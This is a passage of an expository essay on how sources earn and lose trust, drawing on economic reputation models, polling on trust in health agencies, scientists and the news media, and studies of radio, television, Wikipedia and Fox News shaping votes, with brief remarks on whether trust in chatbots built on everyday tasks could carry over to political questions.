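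Some political claims are easy to check, such as whether a bill passed or how a senator voted. A source can earn a reputation for accuracy on these claims and then rely on that reputation to be believed when it interprets the bill. Users can check far more of a chatbot's work, because they find out the same day whether the recipe worked or the spreadsheet formula gave the right total. If trust earned on such tasks carries over to contested questions, the slow feedback in politics will hardly delay people's trust in a chatbot.

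Neither experiment tested whether trust earned on everyday questions carries over to political ones, because the last question was always much like the earlier ones. But even a little carry-over could be enough. If each correct everyday answer counted for only a tenth as much as a correct political one, a user would need 160 of them to go from 0.50 to 0.90, which would take sixteen days at ten a day.

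One result from Jones and colleagues is evidence against trust carrying over much from one subject to another. In their third experiment, a good record also increased reliance on the one-line hints, from 6% to 25% among people with feedback, and there was no reliable evidence that conversation made the record more valuable. Participants may therefore have trusted the AI as they would an instrument that had given good readings, which would give them no reason to rely on it for unrelated subjects. However, trust could still carry over because people often use one product for everything, and a chatbot answers political questions in the same confident prose as it uses for correct answers about spreadsheets. Users can also form a general impression that the source means well, and an impression of its motives applies to more subjects than an impression of its competence.

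### Sources that behave well in order to be believed

Economists have also studied sources that choose when to tell the truth. Sobel (1985) modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party cannot prove reliable by words alone and has to provide accurate and valuable information repeatedly. This gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while. Sobel's theory describes when it is better to maintain such a reputation than to exploit it.

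Imagine that the resident thinks the Harbour Institute is equally likely to be honest or to be a front for the bus company. An honest institute always tells the truth. A front, she supposes, would tell the truth 80% of the time. The chance that it would make ten true statements in a row is then 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 0.11. After ten true statements, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the institute is honest as

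1 / (1 + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

If a front would tell the truth 95% of the time, the same ten statements raise the probability only to 0.63. If it would always tell the truth until the week of the vote, the probability stays at 0.50 no matter how many true statements she sees before then.

Her estimate of the institute's reliability on roadworks goes up in every case. In the beta model, ten correct announcements raise it from 0.50 to 0.86. She can therefore be right to believe the next leaflet about a road closure. But a good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest source would have had a worse one, so she may have learned nothing about what the institute will do when the tram is at stake.

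*Good Lies*, a theoretical paper about politicians and their advisors, suggests that a politician might gain something if a biased advisor lies early, when less depends on his advice. If the advisor ignores what he knows and recommends a tax break for a particular industry, the politician may start to doubt his integrity and can consider replacing him. If the advisor is honest for now, his preferences stay hidden.

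Honest sources sometimes make mistakes, so a single false claim doesn't prove that the institute is dishonest. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is good but imperfect. When a guru's tip fails, investors can't tell whether he lied or was unlucky. Benabou and Laroque conclude that he can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

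A hypothetical example shows how hard occasional lies can be to detect. An honest guru is right 90% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but lies about one tip in ten, so he is right 82% of the time. After one bad tip, an investor lowers the probability that the guru is honest from 50% to 36%, but seven good tips more than restore it. It would take about 75 tips, on average, for the dishonest guru's record to bring that probability down to 10%, which is nearly a year and a half at one tip a week.

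Benabou and Laroque, like Sobel, assumed that honest sources simply tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether they always would. In his model an advisor reports one of two things to a decision maker, who sets a policy somewhere between 0 and 1 and would choose 0.5 without advice. An honest advisor wants the right policy. A biased one always wants a higher number. If neither has a future reputation to protect, the honest advisor reports what she has learned and the biased one always recommends "high". On hearing "high", the decision maker sets the policy at

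(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is the probability that the advisor is honest and γ is how often her information is right. With γ at 0.9, an advisor whom the decision maker thinks 10% likely to be honest moves the policy from 0.50 to 0.52. One with a reputation of 90% moves it to 0.83, more than fifteen times as far. That difference is what a biased advisor stands to gain from behaving well beforehand.

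The honest advisor also wants to be heard in future, and this can lead her to lie. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other issues. So she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. In the model, a "high" recommendation damages her reputation even when it proves correct, because a biased advisor would make it more often. If she cares enough about her reputation, the decision maker learns nothing from her, so the suspicion that protects an audience from bad advice can also deprive it of good advice.

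Sources can also build a reputation by agreeing with their audience. A reader who can't check a report will compare it with what she already believes, and Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* that this is reasonable when she is unsure how good the source is. Suppose she is 80% sure that crime is rising, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or bad, meaning right half the time. She should raise her probability that the newspaper is good from 50% to 60% if it reports that crime is rising, and lower it to 34% if it reports that crime is falling. Even a newspaper that cares only about looking accurate therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs.

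If the reader later learns for certain that crime fell, the paper that reported the fall goes up to 64% and the one that reported a rise drops to 17%. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an article on the research, explains that a firm has more incentive to tell the truth when the truth is more likely to come out. The theory therefore predicts more bias in reporting on foreign wars than in weather forecasts and sports scores, as Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) notes. It also means that a new source on contested questions can earn trust faster by flattering its audience's opinions than by being right.

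### What limits exploitation

In these models, a dishonest source loses credibility if people catch it lying, so it has a reason to lie less. Morris calls this restraint the discipline effect. Until the source uses its credibility to deceive its audience, they get some good information from it.

How strongly a source is restrained from lying depends on the odds of getting caught and on how much it values the future. Suppose being believed gives the institute one unit of influence a month, and it values each month at 90% of the one before. Keeping its reputation indefinitely is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10 units. If everyone would see through a lie and stop listening for good, the institute will lie only to gain more than 10 units. If the chance of exposure is only one in five, the expected loss is 2 units, so the institute will lie for any gain above that. An institute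 that values each month at half the one before has a reputation worth only 2 units, so it would lie for any larger gain even if exposure were certain. Any actor whose lead over its rivals is temporary likewise has less reason to preserve its reputation.

A reputation for competence can weaken an adviser's restraint. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) models an adviser who will be dismissed if the decision maker thinks he is probably incompetent. As his reputation improves, pushing his own agenda becomes more attractive, because a piece of advice that turns out badly is less likely to get him dismissed.

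Audiences can begin by relying on a source for small decisions and raise the stakes only as it proves itself. This delays a dishonest source but does not stop one patient enough to wait for the largest decision. Audiences can also test the source on questions where a biased one would be tempted to lie, because honest answers to other questions are weak evidence of its motives. They can consult rival sources too. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about what happened, and they find that competition between separately owned news outlets can reduce it. The resident could compare the institute's tram figures with those of an engineer who has no stake in the outcome, but she would need to do so before the vote, since a lie discovered a year later would already have influenced it.

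## How trust in experts, media and institutions is lost

Long-established institutions lose trust too, and decades of polling on some of them show how quickly an audience can stop believing a source. These polls are also relevant to the common argument that people who no longer believe newspapers and health agencies will more readily believe new sources.

### Is trust easier to destroy than to create?

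In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Slovic (1993) argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. About a hundred college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. Some were good news, such as a year without a reported safety problem, and others were bad, such as officials covering up a possible fault. The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

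The bad news had far more effect. The only good news that moved the students much was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down.

Slovic offered several explanations. Bad news is usually a distinct event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often that nothing happened, and nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation represents. People also tend to believe sources of bad news more than sources of good news. Once they distrust an institution, they avoid it or interpret its later actions as confirming their distrust, so they seldom encounter anything that would change their minds. Slovic saw distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

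According to the archive record of the survey, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the students were predicting their own reactions to a fictitious plant and rated each event as though it were the only one. The results therefore don't show how many safe years it would take to outweigh a cover-up. The events also differed in their value as evidence, since well-run and badly run plants both have quiet years, but a cover-up is strong evidence about the managers. Even someone with no bias towards bad news would give it more weight, much as the resident in the tram example lost more trust over one wrong date than she gained from one right one.

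*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two later surveys, on the nuclear power and food supply industries. In both, trust depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry.

In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tried to separate the effect of bad news from the effect of people's existing attitudes, using news about genetically modified food and a sample of 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But most of the British public opposed such food, so people might simply have given more weight to news that agreed with them. When Poortinga and Pidgeon divided the sample by attitude, they found that this explained most of the difference. Supporters and opponents each interpreted events in line with what they already believed, though bad news still had more effect than good news on the people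 in between.

The asymmetry principle therefore seems to hold best where people have no firm view. A committed supporter may dismiss a scandal that an opponent takes as proof of what they already believed. If attitudes to information sources work the same way, a new source is more vulnerable to losing trust than an old one, because it has few committed supporters when it makes its first visible mistake.

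### Sudden loss

In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and vaccinators. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later compared children by birth date and district, and estimated that vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of local support for Islamist parties. Reliance fell as well as stated trust, since parents left their children unvaccinated even though most vaccinators had played no part in the deception.

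In the United States, public confidence in three federal health agencies fell between September 2024 and February 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has repeatedly asked a national panel whether these agencies give trustworthy information about public health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and recommends vaccines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research. In September 2024, between 72% and 74% of adults were confident in them (Medical Economics, 2026). Confidence in the CDC fell from 72% to 64% by August 2025, and in February 2026 confidence in all three agencies was between 60% and 62% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

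Most of the early decline was among Democrats. Their confidence in the three agencies fell from 87–94% in September 2024 to 65–70% in August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Between those dates, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took charge of the department that oversees the agencies. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, then the centre's director, attributed the decline to Democrats who had thought more highly of the agencies under a Democratic president. Democrats were still more confident in the agencies than Republicans were.

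Many Democrats seem to have reacted to a change in the agencies' leadership. There was no scandal like the one in Pakistan, and no single error explains the decline. *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) summarises the February 2026 survey, in which 67% of adults were confident in the agencies' career scientists but only 43% in their leaders. This distinction is reasonable, because an institution's track record under one set of leaders is weaker evidence of how it will perform under the next. An institution can therefore lose trust built over decades even if it has not yet said anything false. The poll cannot show whether the new leaders deserved less trust.

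### Half a century of decline in the news media

Trust in the American news media has fallen much more slowly. Gallup asks people how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025) reports that between 68% and 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the 1970s, compared with 53% in 1997, 44% in 2004 and 28% in 2025. That is an average loss of about 0.8 points a year, too small to notice from one year to the next.

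Trust in the media declined unevenly, and part of the timing is unknown. Gallup did not ask the question for about two decades before 1997, so the first large drop could have happened gradually or suddenly at any point in that gap. In the early 2000s, just over 50% of people in each of the four age groups that Gallup compares trusted the media. Trust has since fallen in all four, so the decline is not simply a result of trusting older people dying and sceptical younger people replacing them. It has fallen least among people aged 65 and over, 43% of whom trusted the media in 2023–2025, compared with no more than 28% of any younger group.

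Trust in the media rose to 33% in September 2026, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026), but it isn't clear how much this rise means. Three months earlier, Gallup had asked a differently worded question about confidence in particular institutions and found television news and newspapers at record lows. Those results were reported in *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which surveys dozens of countries, put trust in news at 37% in 2026, the lowest since its series began in 2015.

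### When only one side loses trust

National averages can hide a partisan split. In April 2020, 87% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, compared with 77% in the survey Pew published in January 2026. Almost all of the decline was among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* shows that their confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and then stayed roughly level. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats.

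If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 45% of adults, a 22-point fall among them would lower the national figure by about 10 points (0.45 × 22), which accounts for the whole decline.

All of these people lived through the same pandemic and could hear the same scientists, so a source's track record alone doesn't easily explain why their trust differed. The difference makes more sense if prior attitudes determine what people count as an error, as they did for genetically modified food. Someone who thought school closures were unnecessary would think the scientists who recommended them were wrong, while someone who thought the closures were prudent would not. Pew's figures don't test this explanation, and party leaders' attacks on scientists, or praise for them, could have produced the same pattern.

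Trust in the news media has also split by party, and even more widely. In 2018, 76% of Democrats trusted the media, compared with at most 21% of Republicans, a gap of at least 55 points. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to 28 points, mostly because Democrats had lost trust.

The three patterns overlap. The federal health agencies' loss of trust was both sudden and partisan, and the news media's long decline includes several partisan swings. A partisan split is the greatest threat to a source that wants influence across a whole country, because actions that keep one side's trust may lose the other's. It may do little harm to a source that needs only one side's trust.

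### What repairs trust

Experiments suggest that the best response to an accusation depends on what people think went wrong. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When the accusation was incompetence, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it was dishonesty, a denial worked better, which gives dishonest sources a reason to deny what they did. One explanation is that people forgive a single lapse in skill because capable people make mistakes, but take a single dishonest act as a sign of character. Admitting to dishonesty would then do more harm than the apology does good.

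Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) tracked trust over repeated rounds of a game played for money. A player who had behaved selfishly could regain trust by behaving well for several consecutive rounds, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the player had also lied, trust did not fully recover during the game, even with a promise, an apology and consistent good behaviour. The game was played in a laboratory over a short time, so the study does not show whether trust would recover over a longer period.

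Corrections can also reduce trust. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and several colleagues found that when a news outlet corrected its mistake, readers' beliefs became more accurate but they trusted the outlet less. An outlet that cares only about its reputation may do better to stay quiet and hope nobody notices. Outside checks avoid some of this problem because the audience doesn't have to take the institution's word. The students in Slovic's study may have taken the citizens' board seriously because it had power as well as information.

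Polls give a rough idea of how long repair takes outside the laboratory. The table shows American adults unless it names a party.

| Trust or confidence in | Fall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023 | 77% in the survey published in January 2026 |
| Science as a mostly positive influence on society | 73% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 | 61% in the survey published in January 2026 |
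| News media | 32% in 2016, then a record low | 45% in 2018 |
| News media, Republicans only | 8% in 2025 | 22% in 2026 |
| Federal health agencies | 72–74% in September 2024 to 60–62% in February 2026 | 59–61% in August 2026 |

Confidence in scientists has recovered slowly. It fell 14 points in three and a half years and has since regained four. Three of those points had returned by 2024, when The Spokesman-Review quoted Pew's Alec Tyson calling the change "a slight uptick". The share of people who believe science does mostly good has regained about a quarter of its loss, according to figures from the Pew Research Center (2026). A more encouraging poll for Research!America (2026), a group that lobbies for medical research, found that confidence in scientists rose from 78% to 83% in a year, its highest level since 2020. Pew's longer series is probably the better guide, because Research!America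 has a stake in the answer and its poll asked whether scientists act in "your" best interest, whereas Pew asked about the public's.

Trust in the news media has recovered much faster, but only briefly. Overall trust rose 13 points between 2016 and 2018, while trust among Democrats rose from 51% to 76%. Among Republicans, it rose 14 points in the year to September 2026, reaching its highest level in over a decade. The accuracy of the news is unlikely to have improved enough in either period to explain these increases. Democrats' trust rose after Trump's first election, when much of the press was in open conflict with him, so they may have been approving of an ally. The Republican rise has no such obvious explanation. Both cases suggest that political changes can restore trust that was lost for political reasons, even without an apology.

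A change of leadership doesn't always restore trust. Republican confidence in scientists hardly changed in the first year of Trump's second term, even though a Republican president was again in charge of federal science. Replacing individual officials has not been enough either. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, notes that the head of the FDA's vaccine division resigned in March 2026 and the FDA commissioner left in May. Confidence in the FDA was 62% in February and 59% in August. Kennedy was still running the department that oversees the FDA, so this was at most a partial change of leadership.

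### Does distrust open the way for new sources?

A parent who no longer believes the CDC's advice on vaccines still has to decide whether to vaccinate her child, so she must rely instead on her doctor, a relative, a website or her own judgement. This is the best argument that collapsing trust in old institutions creates an opening for new ones. It is correct but incomplete, and it is harder to determine which of these alternatives people turn to.

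American health polls suggest that people who lost trust have mostly stayed with sources they already knew. Between September 2024 and August 2026, confidence in the three agencies fell about 13 points, while confidence in people's own doctor or other primary care provider fell only from 88% to 87%, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found. Cardiovascular Business' *Public trust in US health agencies falls under Trump* (2026) puts confidence in the American Heart Association, a century-old charity, at 82%, compared with 60% for the CDC. The pattern is similar in news. Most national outlets in the Reuters Institute's American survey lost trust in 2026, but 56% of people still trusted local television news, down three points, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026).

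Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, offer a reason why doctors might keep people's trust so well. People trust sources more when they see them as knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves, and they believe that their doctors are competent, say what they think and share their concerns. A new source might quickly come to be seen as knowledgeable, but it would probably take longer to be seen as honest and similar to its audience.

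None of these figures proves that people switched from one source to another. Trust in the heart association, at 82%, was measured only once, so it may have been just as high before the agencies' troubles began. Survey respondents can also say they trust every source or none, and trust in doctors started at 88%, so it had little room to rise. To show that people switched, we would need to see the same people relying less on one source and more on another.

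There is also some evidence that distrust spreads. Pew asks about eight groups, among them scientists, journalists, business leaders, elected officials and the military, and confidence in all eight fell between 2020 and 2023. If people had been moving their trust from discredited groups to better ones, at least one group should have gained. Gallup's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the federal government to handle problems at home and abroad, and in each of its three branches, was at a record low in October 2026. However, these are correlations between national averages, and the same bad years could have hurt several institutions separately. Trust in the media rose that same autumn, so the pattern isn't universal.

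People who distrust a source do not necessarily leave it. Yariv Tsfati and Joseph Cappella (2003) found that Americans who were sceptical of the mainstream media used alternative outlets somewhat more than others did, but still consumed plenty of mainstream news. In *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters* (2012), Jonathan Ladd finds that people who distrust the media are slower to take in new information and rely more on party loyalty when they vote. Both findings are largely correlational, but if Ladd is right, much of the trust that institutions lose goes to no other source, and new sources face an audience that is harder to inform than before.

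The best causal evidence suggests that using an alternative source can itself reduce trust in the mainstream media. During the 2018 American midterm campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues paid a random part of a panel of 1,037 people to change their browser settings and the accounts they followed so that they would see more of either Fox News or HuffPost. The extra exposure had little detectable effect on their political opinions. But up to a year later, people in both groups trusted the mainstream media less than those whose settings had stayed the same. People who start using a new source for some other reason may therefore lose trust in its older rivals, even if those rivals have not discredited themselves.

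## How long radio, television, the web and social media took to gain influence

Several new media influenced politics before most people trusted them or even had access to them. German radio affected a national vote in 1929, when most households had no set. Television did not overtake newspapers as the medium Americans were most inclined to believe until 1961, twenty years after commercial broadcasts began.

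The table applies the clocks to seven cases. Wide use means about half of households or adults, in the United States unless the row names another country. A medium counts as trusted once most people say they trust it, or once more people would believe it than would believe any rival. The last column gives the earliest vote in which researchers have detected an effect, or a range of years if they pooled several elections. A dash marks a missing figure.

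| | Launch | Wide use | Majority or leading trust | First measured political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Germany | 1923 | 1934–1938 | – | 1929 referendum |
| Radio, US | 1920 | Early 1930s | – | Turnout, 1920–1940 |
| Television, US | 1941 | Mid-1950s | 1961 | Turnout, 1940–1970 |
| The web | 1991 | About 2000 | – | Turnout in Italy, 1996–2008 |
| Fox News | 1996 | – | – | 2000 presidential election |
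| Wikipedia | 2001 | About 2010 | 2014 (Britain) | – |
| Social media | 2004 (Facebook) | 2011 | – | Turnout, 2010 |

Counting from television's 1941 American launch can exaggerate how long it took to gain influence. The Second World War soon stopped American factories from making sets, and fewer than one household in ten had one in 1950. Television overtook newspapers only about a decade later.

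Some of the effects in the last column may have little to do with belief. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) note in *The Fox News Effect* that economists have found that the spread of radio raised turnout in American elections and that of television lowered it. Television could have lowered turnout by drawing people away from newspapers that covered politics more fully, whether or not viewers believed what they watched.

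### Television overtakes newspapers

In 1959, the pollster Elmo Roper began asking Americans which version of a story they would be most inclined to believe if radio, television, magazines and newspapers gave conflicting reports. This question comes close to measuring the third clock, reliance on contested matters, but it records only what people said they would do. Newspapers led by two points in the first survey, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. *Mass Media Believability* (Jacobson, 1969) reports that television took the lead in 1961 and still held it in 1967.

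| Most believable | 1959 | 1964 | 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| Newspapers | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| Magazines | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Radio | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| No answer or don't know | 16% | 18% | 20% |

Roper conducted the 1959 survey just after Americans learned that producers had rigged popular quiz shows, and wanted to know whether the fraud had made people doubt television as a whole. TIME reported a separate survey in which the scandals cut television's favourable rating as a place for advertising from 83% to 49% before it began to recover. Television may therefore have been ahead of newspapers before the scandal, in which case the 1961 result was partly a recovery. Even in 1959, only 9% of Roper's respondents called television the least believable medium, while 24% chose newspapers. Perhaps viewers blamed the quiz producers but still believed the news.

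The Television Information Office, an industry body, paid for Roper's survey. Carter and Greenberg suspected that its questions favoured television, and in *Newspapers or Television* (1965) they tested them on more than 500 adults around San Jose, California. They found a bias in the question about where people got most of their news, because it let people name several media. They found less evidence of bias in the question about conflicting reports. When interviewers asked that question alone, television led newspapers by 46% to 29%. When they first asked people how much of the news on each medium they believed, the lead grew to 53% against 22%. On average, people said they believed 82% of the news on television, 77% on radio and 68% in newspapers.

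About three in ten of the people who preferred television said they could see events happen or trusted its on-the-spot coverage. Another 12% preferred its commentators and reporters, and 18% complained of bias in rival media. Seeing an event feels like checking a report for oneself, which may explain why television did not need a long track record. But it is a poor check, because viewers see only what the producer chose to film.

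Doubts about newspapers also seem to have helped television gain trust. In 1966 Jacobson studied 627 adults in Wisconsin, who rated newspapers as less accurate, less complete and more biased than television. Even those who would believe a newspaper first thought television was more objective.

### Wikipedia's path from suspicion to trust

Wikipedia started with a worse reputation than television did. It launched in January 2001 as an encyclopedia anyone could edit, and many teachers and journalists doubted it could be reliable. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his entry had falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for months. Two years later the history department at Middlebury College told students not to cite Wikipedia.

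Wikipedia was more accurate than its reputation suggested. In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to compare 42 of its science entries with their equivalents in Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the comparison. Most readers probably never heard of this test, but they could check Wikipedia's accuracy themselves when they looked up something they already partly knew, and they could use the footnotes to check the rest.

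Use of Wikipedia grew while the warnings continued. Pew found that the share of American adults who looked things up on it rose from 25% in 2007 to 42% in 2010. Even some judges cited it. In a 2014 YouGov poll, 64% of British adults said they trusted Wikipedia's authors at least a fair amount to tell the truth, compared with 61% for BBC journalists and 83% for Britannica. This was a single survey, so a majority may have trusted Wikipedia some years earlier.

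In 2018 YouTube announced that it would put links to Wikipedia beside videos about conspiracy theories. Colleges had warned students about Wikipedia, and now YouTube was using it to make its own pages more credible. But people mostly consult an encyclopedia for names and dates, so their trust in Wikipedia is weak evidence of how far they would follow it on a disputed political question.

### How to measure a medium's political effect

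To find out whether a new station changed votes, researchers need to compare places that received it with similar places that, for reasons unrelated to politics, did not. Otherwise they may mistake the audience's existing opinions for the station's influence. They often report the result as a persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) define as the share of people receiving a message, and not already agreeing with it, who change their behaviour.

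persuasion rate = change in vote share / (change in share reached × share not already convinced)

Suppose that a conservative channel arrives in a town of 1,000 voters, 40% of whom are Republican. One hundred voters start watching, including 60 who were not already Republican. The Republican share of the vote then rises by 0.6 percentage points, which means that six of those 60 viewers changed their vote. The persuasion rate is 6/60, or 10%.

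The calculation assumes the viewers had the same mix of opinions as the rest of the town. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates the true causal rate, so the figures below are better for rough comparison than for prediction.

### Radio in Germany

German stations began broadcasting in 1923 and 1924 with concerts, plays, weather reports and sport. A 1926 regulation banned political content. In 1929 the government began using radio to oppose a referendum, backed by the Nazis and other right-wing parties, on rejecting war reparations. The government kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler then spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election, the last in which other parties could still compete to some extent.

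In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these two changes in content to measure radio's effect. They calculated each district's signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared changes in the Nazi vote where reception was good and where it was poor. Because engineers had put transmitters near cities, the researchers adjusted for population, distance from large cities and earlier voting. Reception made no detectable difference to the 1928 vote, when radio carried no politics, as expected if the method works.

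Districts with better reception gave the referendum less support in December 1929, within months of the change in programming. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The effect reversed once the Nazis controlled the stations, and they estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

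Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed radio, the persuasion rate was 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazis had less time to persuade voters, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Persuading people not to vote for a party is also easier than persuading them to vote for it, because they can stay at home.

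The Nazis gained this influence in only five weeks, but they did so by taking over existing stations that millions of people already used for music and the weather. Some of the trust those stations had earned on harmless subjects may have carried over to politics, although the study cannot separate this from the effect of hearing Hitler more often. The arrests and violence of those weeks do not easily explain the result, since they also happened in places with poor reception.

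Later broadcasts backfired where listeners were hostile to the message. Adena and colleagues used attacks on Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier, as a sign of long-standing antisemitism in a town. Among towns with such attacks, those with better reception of Nazi radio in the late 1930s had more deportations of Jews and sent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper Der Stürmer. Among towns where a sizeable Jewish community had lived without being attacked, those with better reception had fewer of both. Listeners there may have concluded from the propaganda that the regime was worse than they had thought.

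Something similar happened in Croatia in 2007, when exposure to nationalist radio from neighbouring Serbia raised the vote for Croatia's own extreme nationalists in the villages it reached, with a persuasion rate of 3–4%. Reaching an audience that already regards a source as an enemy can therefore work against that source.

### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting in the 1920s with programmes for children. He turned to politics during the Depression and reached about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). Coughlin supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first. In 1933 about two-thirds of his references to Roosevelt were positive and none negative, but in 1936 almost 80% were negative and none positive.

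Wang tested whether listeners followed him. The study compares 1,978 counties outside the South, allowing for how strong the signal would have been if no hills or other terrain had stood in the way. What remains is mostly the luck of the landscape. Each standard deviation of extra signal lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 points and raised the share of people who listened regularly by about 12.1 points. Wang estimates that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% without Coughlin. The message was to vote against Roosevelt, so his potential voters are the people "not already convinced", and the persuasion rate is

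2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) ≈ 28%

The margin of error is wide, roughly 11% to 46%. The listening figures come from a 1938 poll that asked people to recall what they had listened to before the election. The 70.7% is also an extrapolation, and it implies that one broadcaster lowered the president's share of the vote in these counties by about 12 points, which seems high.

Coughlin was much less successful at getting people to vote for his own candidate, William Lemke of the new Union Party. In a county with an average share of Catholics, nearly all the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon. Lemke made clear gains only where there were many Catholics. The persuasion rate against Roosevelt was also higher in the most Catholic quarter of counties, at about 38%.

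The Catholic results suggest that part of Coughlin's influence came from the Church. In *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an American Economic Association interview about the research, Wang says people trusted him especially because he was a religious authority. Radio let him reach listeners without going through newspapers, but he already had standing as a priest. By 1936 he had also been broadcasting for years, and his earlier support for Roosevelt may have made his criticism more convincing, because listeners could not dismiss it as the complaint of a lifelong opponent.

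### Fox News

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in October 1996 and measurably affected the presidential election four years later. Cable companies added it at different times, often because of contracts and spare channels. By 2000 it reached a fifth of towns and about 35% of households. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived.

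Nationwide, the effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That probably decided the election, because George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers. The range is wide mainly because the channel's audience was uncertain. In one survey, 17% of people recalled watching Fox News in the past week, which implies a persuasion rate of 3–8%. In viewing diaries, only 3.5% had watched for a full half-hour, and attributing the same votes to this smaller audience gives a rate of 11–28%. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter, uses the same estimates and gives 4–8% as its main figure.

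DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in Fox News's influence between 2000 and 2004. Its influence should have faded if viewers had only needed time to recognise the channel's slant and discount it. Viewers may not have discounted the slant enough, or they may have known about it and found the channel convincing anyway.

Later studies estimated Fox News's influence using its position in cable line-ups, since people watch a channel more when it has a low number. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that watching an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of the channel's position raised the Republican vote share among those viewers by 0.3 points. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that, according to their model, removing a cable news channel could change vote shares by up to 6 or 7 points in later years. In *From viewers to voters*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues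 (2024) followed Fox News from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that it had moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right. Its influence thus seems to have lasted, and may well have grown along with its audience.

Fox News also had influence inside the Republican Party. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, studied the Tea Party, a right-wing movement that began in 2009. Exposure to Fox News did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's first rallies. In the 2010 campaign, however, it raised donations to Tea Party candidates and their share of the vote in Republican primaries, mostly among people who were already Republican donors and voters. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between Republicans, and many of the candidates are little known. Kumkale and colleagues' finding that a source matters most when people have no settled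 attitude suggests that the effect would be larger in such contests.

### Social media and the people on it

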